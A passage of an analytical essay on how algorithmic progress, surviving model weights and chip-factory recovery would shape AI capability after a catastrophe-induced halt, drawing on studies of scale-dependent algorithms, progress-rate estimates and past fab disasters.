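If researchers found better methods during a halt, the benefit would depend partly on whether those methods work equally well at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for the methods behind today's language models. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

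Gundlach and colleagues measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach a certain performance and the new one needs only C / f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the compute. Researchers had usually treated the gain as a fixed number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component with an older version to measure how much the newer one contributes. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%. The largest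 single gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it.

The gains also overlapped. Together, the changes the team tested made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before it. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. When the team reverted four components of the transformer at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, compared with a predicted 3.55-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts of a system suit one another. If researchers tested ideas one by one during a halt, the combined gain from that backlog would probably also be smaller than the product of the separate results.

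The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer improved faster than the LSTM as compute grew. Its gain over the LSTM was 7.9 in the smaller runs, 29 in larger ones, and about 77 at the compute typical in 2017, according to the fitted curves. The other changes since 2017 hardly altered how performance grew with compute, so their gains stayed roughly constant.

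Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the Chinchilla laws without new training runs. Developers had previously followed a rule of using most additional compute for larger models, while under the Chinchilla laws model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about the same at moderate scale, but their results diverge as compute grows.

Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Switching to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7, and everything else the team considered for about 2.6. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88% of the total gain when measured logarithmically.

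These figures are extrapolated from small experiments to runs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as large. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the small-scale measurements. Nobody has carefully tuned a very large LSTM, and it is unclear how many developers followed the older rule. The study ends in 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which has driven much of the progress since then. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every variant the team tried.

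### An example of a scale-dependent idea

To illustrate what this means for a halt, suppose a new method has a gain of 2 where the old method needs 10^18 operations, and the gain grows with the fourth root of the old method's compute, C, so that f(C) = 2 × (C / 10^18)^(1/4). The fitted curves for transformers and LSTMs imply similar growth, with an exponent of about 0.28 instead of 0.25.

| Operations with the old method | Gain | Operations with the new method |
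|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2 | 5 × 10^17 |
| 10^22 | 20 | 5 × 10^20 |
| 10^26 | 200 | 5 × 10^23 |

The gain would be only twofold on one small server, where poor tuning could easily hide it, but in a large data centre it would rank among the most important discoveries in the field.

Suppose that the best model before the catastrophe took 10^26 operations to train and that the survivors can manage only 10^24. The new method would match the old frontier with half of those 10^24 operations. With all of them, it would match an old-method run of 2.5 × 10^26 operations, modestly past the old frontier. Once the survivors could again manage a run of 10^26, the new method would match an old-method run of about 1.2 × 10^29. The 100-fold increase in compute would therefore have increased effective compute more than 460-fold.

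Such an idea would therefore still be useful after a 99% loss of compute. The gain would fall from about 1,200 to about 250, because a hundredfold loss is small compared with the range over which the gain grows. Recognising the idea would be harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in small tests, and might even perform worse than the old one. Some ideas from a halt would show their value only as compute grew back, so they would speed up progress over the years of rebuilding, and a sudden jump when work resumed would be less likely.

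The example also assumes an unusually large algorithmic advance. Gundlach and colleagues found only one that large in the period from 2017 to 2023, and a halt of a few years might not produce any. An advance the size of the Chinchilla scaling laws would be far too small to make up for losing 99% of compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much algorithms would have improved if compute had not grown. Based on figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the path that compute actually took, but would have risen only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

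According to the same essay, larger experiments also make scale-dependent ideas easier to find. On a large computer, even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. After a loss of compute, the survivors would run fewer experiments, and each would be worse at picking out the most valuable ideas. On this view, the loss would therefore harm research more than the drop in the number of experiments alone.

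Some methods also become less useful with scale. Forethought cites research which found that data filtering, the removal of poor text from training data, helps small training runs but can hurt very large ones. If scarce compute pushed researchers towards methods for small systems, as Barnett expects, some of their discoveries would lose their value as chips returned, which would shrink the overhang.

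### New programs on old machines

One way to measure how much of a field's progress came from software is to run new programs on old computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) did this for chess. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The modern program Stockfish reaches the same strength on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, so better software would have made the supercomputer unnecessary. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. The author estimates the overhang in chess at about ten years.

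*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared old SAT solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, a task that occurs in checking chip designs and software. The old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, ran on a 2019 server. The new solvers, from 2016 and 2019, ran on a 1999 Pentium III with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Each program had 900 seconds per problem. The new solvers on the old machine did slightly better, so two decades of software progress helped at least as much as two decades of hardware progress.

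These experiments show that old hardware can have much unused potential, which supports the idea that survivors with few chips could do much more with better algorithms. However, the programmers who wrote the new programs had fast computers for development and testing. Although a 1994 processor can run Stockfish, programmers who had only 1994 processors might not have written it. The chess results also suggest that the unused potential depends on the kind of program, because chess engines that use neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do.

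Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that algorithms in areas including SAT solving improved mostly in small steps, with fairly smooth progress over years. If AI research followed that pattern during a halt, the backlog of unapplied improvements would grow steadily with the length of the halt, and a short halt would leave only a small backlog.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did a similar experiment for language models. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and paired old and new recipes with old and new text. They trained models on each pairing with the same small amounts of computing, up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest amount, the 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe, and the 2025 text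 was 12 times as efficient as the 2019 text. Measured together, recipes and text improved about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the whole period.

By this measure, six years of public research would make up for losing about 93% of compute. This rate of progress is much slower than most forecasters assume, though Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure may be too low for large systems. Some improvements help only at larger scale, and others made very large training runs possible without saving compute in small ones. But better text may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. As with chess, the recipes came from researchers whose access to compute kept growing.

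If most of the progress came from data, a halt might interrupt less of it, because curators can compare two collections of text by training small models on each, which takes few chips. However, the supply of text is limited, since the newer collections are mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages.

### How fast algorithms improve

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling for current AI range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Researchers infer all of these estimates from the training compute and test scores of released models, not from controlled experiments.

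The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that two other sources give similar numbers, including a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The 60-fold figure comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, Scher measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across the scores is 57-fold a year, but the median is 16-fold, and results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher repeated the calculation without them and got an average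 of 44-fold and the same median, and the reader withdrew the objection. Other problems remain, such as developers now preparing their models more thoroughly for benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The two estimates differ mainly in what they measure. Scher's includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system. It also counts the gains newer models get from computing for longer before they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

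Most importantly for a halt, Scher measured how quickly developers can match existing capabilities with less compute. A small model can learn from the output of a larger one, and developers who know that a capability is possible have a clearer target. For example, a version of Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba used a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen2.5 model from about seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. Developers who had lost 90% of their chips would face a similar task in returning to the old frontier, and one of Scher's faster rates might apply to them if the old models or their output survived. Scher's figures don't measure progress past the old frontier, which would require new capabilities.

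*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score to compare models across many years. It assumes that capability equals k × log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. It estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and then tracks how b rose over time. The estimated gain is about 6-fold a year, though estimates from the individual generations range from 1-fold to 50-fold.

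Their model implies that capability would keep rising by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stayed fixed, which is more than half of the roughly 0.55 points a year that the best models have been gaining. This estimate seems to apply to a war that destroyed the fabs and spared the data centres, but it assumes that algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues warn that the rate might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, and that they had too little data to check. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the progress counted in b came from growing compute, and capability would rise by less than 0.3 points a year without that growth.

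In Epoch AI's essay, a researcher who worked on both of Ho's studies now guesses that the rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He finds that hard to believe if it refers only to new algorithms. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain most of the difference. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. That is some evidence that progress can continue while training compute is flat, although developers in that year were not short of chips for experiments.

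The table applies the catch-up formula to these rates, for a developer left with a tenth of its compute.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small fixed budgets | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Forethought, compute fixed at 10^18 operations | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and others (2024), pre-training | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
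| Ho and colleagues (2025), benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 years |
| Scher's median | 16-fold | 0.8 years |
| Scher's weighted average | 57-fold | 0.6 years |

The rows apply to different situations. The rows showing the slowest progress are the most relevant to survivors who must discover new methods with a fixed stock of chips, though even these come from years when researchers had more and more compute. The rows showing the fastest progress apply to survivors who are rebuilding a known capability with the help of older models. This evidence therefore supports a quick recovery to the old frontier much better than it supports a jump past it.

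### AI systems as research labour

All of these rates come from periods when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems now do some of it, so a loss of chips reduces the labor available for research as well as the computing power for experiments.

Suppose that research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and the compute available for experiments, and that AI provides a quarter of the labour. If 90% of the chips disappear and all the human researchers keep working, compute falls to 10% of its old level and labour to about 78% (75% from humans and 2.5% from AI). Research then continues at 28% of its old speed. It would continue at 32% if AI had provided none of the labour, and at 10% if AI had provided all of it.

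| Share of research labour from AI | Speed with a tenth of the chips and all the people | Speed with all the chips and half the people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 71% |
| A quarter | 28% | 79% |
| All | 10% | 100% |

The effect is modest when AI does a quarter of the work, but it would grow with that share. AI labour makes research more vulnerable to the loss of chips and less vulnerable to the loss of people. In a pandemic that left the data centres running, AI researchers could keep producing ideas while their human colleagues were ill. They could probably also keep training models, in which case there would be no real halt and little backlog. If a war destroyed the data centres, the survivors would lose both AI labour and the ability to run experiments, so an algorithmic overhang would build up more slowly than it would have a few years earlier.

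Survivors could offset part of this loss by moving chips from other uses to research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress without large training runs, because a trained model needs only a few chips to run. If so, a small stock of surviving chips could support a large amount of research.

How far that research could get without large experiments is disputed. Epoch AI's essay expects a shortage of compute to be a serious obstacle, because so much past progress came from scaling up a few methods. It also says that automated researchers might get around the shortage by finding many small improvements, or by building better data and practice tasks for training. Patel and Han likewise think that AI systems could speed up work on data, where a researcher can try a change and measure the result directly. If an algorithmic overhang built up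 after a large loss of chips, data work would be its most likely source, since it depends more on labour and small tests than on very large training runs.

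## What surviving copies of trained models would restore

A trained model is a file, so it is much easier to preserve than the other things AI development depends on. New chips require a working fab, and a new researcher needs years of education, but anyone with a large enough drive can copy a model's weights exactly in a few hours. Survivors can run the copy without repeating the training, so the weights set a minimum level of AI capability after an involuntary halt.

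Surviving weights alone can't cause a jump past the pre-pause frontier, but they could contribute to one if researchers found better ways to train existing models further during the pause. The evidence on both points comes mostly from ordinary model releases and training experiments that were not designed to study catastrophes.

### The hardware needed to run a stored model

Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model, because the chips have to hold all of its parameters while it runs. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the model fits in one machine.

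Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, is a model of this size. According to *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, the 4-bit version is a 605-gigabyte file and needs about 630 gigabytes of memory. The file is larger than the calculated 500 gigabytes because the compression keeps some parameters at higher precision. Eight 80-gigabyte chips could barely hold this version, leaving little room for long documents. Newer chips have more memory, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral's own compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips.

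Unsloth also made smaller versions and measured how often each version's first choice for the next token (a word or fragment of a word) matches the original's.

| Version of Mistral Large 4 | File size | Memory needed | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 630 GB | 97.8% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 310–390 GB | 95.6% |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 256–270 GB | 90.6% |

The smallest version should fit on a desktop Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. It would run slowly, and its loss on long, difficult tasks is probably greater than the percentage, because small errors accumulate. Even so, people without a data centre would have a usable model from 2026.

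Training the same model took far more hardware. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral used 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. Four such chips would need about 170 years to do the same amount of computation. A commenter at AI Impacts pointed out that this gap widens as models grow, because a model three times as large takes about three times as much computation to run but nine times as much to train.

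### Which weights would survive

The minimum capability that could be restored depends on which files survive. Open weights have an advantage because nobody limits the number of copies. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4 from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, and Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* offers a second set of files there. Since both sets are on the same site, the most important copies after a catastrophe would be those that companies, universities and hobbyists had already downloaded. Franzen notes that Mistral is marketing the model to governments and businesses that want to run it on their own machines. This should spread copies across many countries.

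Developers of closed models have a reason to keep fewer copies, because each one is another target for thieves. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think that China could very likely steal an American model if it tried. Keeping fewer copies reduces the risk of theft but makes it more likely that a disaster would destroy them all, although a successful theft would leave a copy in another country. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that deliberate attacks on rival AI projects would reliably work, partly because developers could rebuild their data centres or move training elsewhere. But a developer could continue from where it stopped only if its weights and code survived outside the destroyed data centre.

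A trained model is much more likely to survive if many copies of it exist. If each copy independently has a probability p of surviving, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, three copies give a 14% chance and a hundred copies give more than 99%. Real copies are less independent than this, since a single attack could destroy several data centres in one region, but models with open weights would still be much more likely to survive than models with only a few copies.

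If only open weights survived, the best remaining model would probably be weaker than the old frontier. Mistral published blind comparisons in which graders preferred the coding answers of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, to those of Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening in late 2025. Survivors would have to close that gap to return to the old frontier, though they would know that the missing capabilities were possible.

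Little public evidence exists on how closed developers back up their weights. Storage life probably matters little in a halt of a few years, since hard drives often last five years or more and manufacturers rate some magnetic tape for up to 30 years in a cool, dry room. After a halt of several decades, the files would be readable only if somebody had kept copying them onto new drives or had stored them unusually well.

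Weights are also of little use without software to run them. Unsloth lists three programs that can run Mistral Large 4 (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), and users need a version that supports it. The usual instructions tell users to download both the program and the weights from the internet. Someone who had saved only the weights would have to find a copy of the program or write a new one from a description of the model's design. Skilled programmers could write one for a well-documented open model, but the software and design documents for a closed model may exist only inside the company that developed it.

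Improving a model takes training code and data as well as its weights, but these don't have to be large. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions averaging 122 tokens each, which would take up less than 20 megabytes. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, released weights, training data and code together, so anyone who saved all three could continue the work after a halt.

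### What new methods can add to an old model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest example of a new method greatly improving an existing model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek took the pre-trained base model of DeepSeek-V3 and added only reinforcement learning. The model attempted reasoning problems with known answers, and simple rules rewarded it for correct results. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each question.

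According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same work, the reinforcement learning took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours. That is about 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at rental prices. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for training DeepSeek-V3, so the reinforcement learning added only 3.6% to the compute. With a quarter of the chips, and some care to fit the model into their memory, the run would have taken about five weeks.

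This is stronger evidence for an algorithmic overhang than most of the experiments with small models. Suppose a catastrophe had stopped AI development just after DeepSeek pre-trained V3, and researchers had developed the reinforcement learning method on small models during the halt. Once they had a few hundred chips, they could have applied it to the stored weights within weeks. The earlier catch-up formula is for developers who train from scratch, who need better algorithms to make up for all the lost compute before they can pass the old frontier. Improving a stored model avoids that requirement.

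However, the rise from 15.6% overstates the gain, because a base model answers questions poorly until it has had some post-training. The finished DeepSeek-V3 assistant, which was built on the same base and already in use, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, and R1-Zero roughly doubled that. On a standard test of fixing real software faults, R1-Zero scored 43.2%, barely above V3's 42.0%. Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero as narrowly focused on reasoning, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer.

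The 101,000 chip-hours also exclude the team's earlier experiments with a smaller model, and such experiments can take up a large part of the total computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training an open model with 32 billion parameters took about nine days. The developers ran each stage several times because theory offered little guidance on settings. Researchers who had tested a method on small models during a halt would probably still need several attempts on the large one.

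More recent models have also improved considerably after pre-training. Three additional weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28% to 41%. Even if Mistral used all 4,000 of its training chips for those weeks, the additional training would have taken about a third as much compute as the original training run. Mistral says the gains show no sign of levelling off.

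Moshkov and colleagues trained two versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters, to specialise in mathematical proofs. They used 512 GB200 chips to train one on example proofs and 1,088 for reinforcement learning on the other. Together, the two specialists and the original model scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. A much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, also reached olympiad gold-medal level after training on 338,000 examples and 200 steps of reinforcement learning, according to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model's weights would take up about 15 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card.

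Some changes to a model's basic design are possible without training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers replaced an existing model's attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text to each other, with one that needs less computation for long texts. This took further pre-training on about 944 billion tokens, some 6% of the 14.8 trillion used for the original V3. Post-training then used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, a much larger share than for R1-Zero. If that share keeps growing, survivors with few chips will find it harder to apply the newest post-training methods in full.

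### Why an old model may stop improving

Several of these gains depended on stronger models. Moshkov and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the example proofs for their fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), 30 steps of reinforcement learning alone raised a small model's score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 21.7% to 24.9%. When the model first learned from solutions written by stronger models, it reached 48.7%. After a catastrophe, developers could use the best surviving model to train weaker ones, which would help bring them up to the old frontier. They would have no stronger model to train the best one, so passing the old frontier would depend on reinforcement learning or some new method. R1-Zero's result suggests that much longer reinforcement learning can achieve a great deal without a stronger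 model.

Reinforcement learning of this kind also requires problems that the model solves only some of the time, because it learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts. A strong starting model can therefore learn from harder problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that with a small compute budget, extra reinforcement learning did not make up for weaker pre-training. Once pre-training had produced a strong enough model, it was better to spend a larger share of additional compute on reinforcement learning. Survivors with the weights of a strong model would already be at that point and would not have to repeat the pre-training.

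What a stored model learned before the halt also affects how much it gains from new training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on additional mathematical text with a model four times as large that had not seen that text. The smaller model gained substantially more from reinforcement learning on mathematics. A stored model may therefore respond poorly to new training in fields that its developers neglected. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that separate post-training runs on the same base model tend to fix the same problems, while a different base model improves on different ones. Groups of survivors who all had the same model would often duplicate each other's progress, so a varied collection of old models would be more valuable than many copies of one.

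A stored model therefore has limited potential for improvement, and most of that potential comes from pre-training before the halt. Better methods can extract more of it, possibly enough to jump past the old frontier in mathematics or programming. A lasting improvement across many fields would probably require new pre-training, which takes much more compute.

### Many copies from one file

One surviving file is enough to run as many copies of a model as the available chips can support. AI Impacts notes that powerful AI systems might remain rare if the hardware to run them were still expensive. After a catastrophe, AI might be rare at first for that reason, then become common as chip production recovered. If each copy of Mistral Large 4 needs four chips, a survivor with 40 chips can run ten copies, and a rebuilt 4,000-chip cluster could run a thousand. Each copy can also handle many requests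 at once. Some copies could work as AI researchers, which would speed up the search for better methods.

The amount of work AI systems do could therefore grow very quickly during a recovery, even if no individual system was better than before. It could also return to its old level before the number of chips did. Suppose that, before the halt, developers used 60% of their chips for training and experiments and 40% for running models. Survivors who used every chip to run copies would need only 40% as many chips to do the same amount of work.

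Many copies working together can also solve problems that a single attempt would not. At the mathematical olympiad, the system built by Moshkov and colleagues began with 384 attempts at each problem, had its models judge the proofs, and used their criticism to improve the best ones if none passed. It found all six of its submitted proofs within 1,464 chip-hours, which eight chips of the same type could supply in about eight days. The score did not rise after that, although the search continued on the harder problems. On two problems, the models had also given their own answers substantial credit, but the official graders gave each answer one point out of seven. More copies can search more widely, but they don't reliably catch mistakes they all tend to make.

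### Competition with survival needs

After a severe catastrophe, hospitals, water pumps and communications would get electricity first, and a government with an unreliable power supply would be unlikely to restart a data centre just to train a better model. This objection is strongest after a large nuclear war and much weaker after a pandemic that left the power grid working.

It also applies more to training models than to running them. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as eight average American homes, and a diesel generator could supply it. Training Mistral Large 4 would have taken several megawatts for two months. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning falls in between. At 10 kilowatts per server, it would have used about 130 megawatt-hours, roughly what 12 American homes use in a year. Survivors might treat a working model as part of the emergency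 response, since it could help with medical questions and repairs when no expert was available.

Surviving AI servers have few other emergency uses, because their chips cannot control a water pump or a radio. A reopened fab, however, might have to make chips for power grids, vehicles and weapons before it made any for AI. Survival needs would therefore delay large training runs and the spread of copies more than they would delay the first use of a surviving model.

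## How long damaged chip factories and data centres take to replace

Survivors could run a stored model on a handful of chips, but training a much better one would take thousands. The source of those chips would depend on which parts of the industry the catastrophe had destroyed. Past disasters show that a damaged chip factory can restart within months when the rest of the world is intact. They are a poor guide to the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, because the recoveries relied on suppliers and engineers that the disasters had spared.

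### The steps behind a new AI chip

Nvidia designs most AI chips but outsources their manufacture, mainly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes TSMC as the only company producing chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI needs.

TSMC's factories print circuits onto silicon discs with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options in a Chinese invasion, say TSMC makes nearly 90% of the most advanced chips and has half of all ASML machines. They add that the machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff.

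The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data as fast as the processor needs it. Most of this memory comes from South Korea. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a single base, and TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan too. The chip is useful only once a data centre can supply it with electricity and cooling.

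Every chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits output. Suppose that before a war the world could supply each of these for 100,000 chips a month, and that afterwards it can supply processors for 20,000, memory for 100,000 and packaging for 5,000. It can then finish only 5,000 chips a month, and another fab would not increase output until somebody built more packaging plants.

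Recovery time depends on whether the repairs can happen in parallel. If ASML's factory survives, the company can build lithography machines while construction crews build the fab, so recovery takes as long as the slower job. If ASML's factory is also destroyed, someone has to rebuild it first, and that time is added to the time needed to make the machines.

| Pattern of damage | Step that would probably set the pace | Likely wait for new AI chips |
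|---|---|---|
| Hardware spared (a pandemic) | Getting staff and supplies back to the fabs | Weeks to months |
| Fabs lost, installed chips spared (a war over Taiwan) | Packaging for chips made elsewhere, then new fabs | Months for a trickle, years for large numbers |
| Both lost (a large nuclear war) | Electricity and transport, then the makers of chemicals and machinery | Many years, possibly decades |

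The waits in the table are rough judgments. Evidence for the shorter ones comes from factories that flooded, burned or shook.

### Factories that recovered

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped Renesas Electronics' Naka factory, north of Tokyo. The factory made microcontrollers, the small chips that control car engines and household appliances. Some of the largest machines tore loose from the floor and turned over, but the buildings stayed structurally sound. The head of Renesas' American subsidiary told The Detroit Bureau that this was "the key break we got", because repairs inside could start at once.

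A production veteran recalled in The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013) that an early plan was to restart mass production in September and make the first deliveries the following January. Moving production to other factories would have taken nearly a year. Toyota, Honda, Nissan, Canon and other customers sent staff to help. By late April, Renesas had more than 2,000 additional workers from outside companies at the site (Renesas, 2011). Mass production resumed on one line on 1 June and on the other on 6 June, about 12 weeks after the earthquake.

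Supply did not fully recover as soon as production restarted. In June, Renesas expected shipments to return to their old level by the end of September, and only with the help of its other factories and outside manufacturers. It warned that this schedule depended on stable electricity and no further aftershock damage. According to Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery*, the Naka plant itself reached 90% of its original capacity in September, and some production moved to fabs in Singapore and Taiwan.

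Damage to chip factories can disrupt customers for months because chips are harder to replace than most parts. *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) reports that Toyota needed three months to return to its earlier production level after the earthquake. When a fire in 1997 destroyed a plant that made most of Toyota's supply of several brake parts, other suppliers took over the work, and Toyota resumed normal operations within six days. After the earthquake, other suppliers could not take over production of customised microcontrollers in the same way. The earthquake also damaged chemical plants, causing a shortage of hydrogen peroxide, which chipmakers need.

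Ten years later, on 19 March 2021, plating equipment at Naka caught fire and burned for five and a half hours. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that the fire covered 600 square metres, about 5% of the clean room (the dust-free hall where chips are made). It affected 23 machines and damaged the water supply and air conditioning. The whole line stopped for four weeks.

When the line restarted on 17 April, capacity was just under 10% of normal. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) gave the end of May as the target for full capacity and said that 17 replacement machines would arrive within April. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reported that the line reached full output on 24 June and that the company expected shipments to return to normal only around the third week of July. A fire in a twentieth of one clean room therefore reduced deliveries for about four months, even though equipment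 makers could supply most of the machines within weeks and other factories took over some of the production.

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a cluster of factories. Thailand assembled about 40% of the world's hard drives, and many parts suppliers had built plants near the assembly lines. At Western Digital's plant in Bang Pa-In, the water reached 1.8 metres. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes how the company sent in divers to retrieve machines before the water went down, then took them apart, cleaned them and reassembled them. It eventually restored about 80% of the damaged machinery. The first new drive came off the line 46 days after the flood.

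According to IEEE Spectrum, the plant needed another couple of months to return to normal capacity. The trade magazine TWICE reported that Western Digital as a whole would recover more slowly, regaining its pre-flood capacity by the third quarter of 2012. The company shipped 28.5 million drives in the quarter after the flood, down from 52.2 million a year earlier.

The rest of the industry could not fill the gap. Evertiq's *Thailand floods cost Western Digital over $200 million* (2011) reported Western Digital's estimate that the industry would supply about 120 million drives that quarter against demand for 170 to 180 million. *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012) cites a forecast that production would recover within a year but prices would not return to their old level until 2014. Buyers of AI chips might likewise pay more for years after damaged factories reopen.

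These recoveries were fast partly because the damage was local. Renesas's customers could lend it thousands of workers, equipment makers had machines to sell it, and other fabs could take its orders. Western Digital could afford a repair bill of hundreds of millions of dollars. After a catastrophe that hit many countries, customers might be short of staff themselves, and several damaged fabs might be waiting for the same machines.

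The factories were also easier to re-equip than a leading-edge fab. Microcontrollers and hard drives do not need ASML's most advanced machines, which are so complex that the company sells only a few dozen a year.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran suggests that data centres can be hard to restore, even though a company with money can normally buy new servers and put up another building. At the start of March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026).

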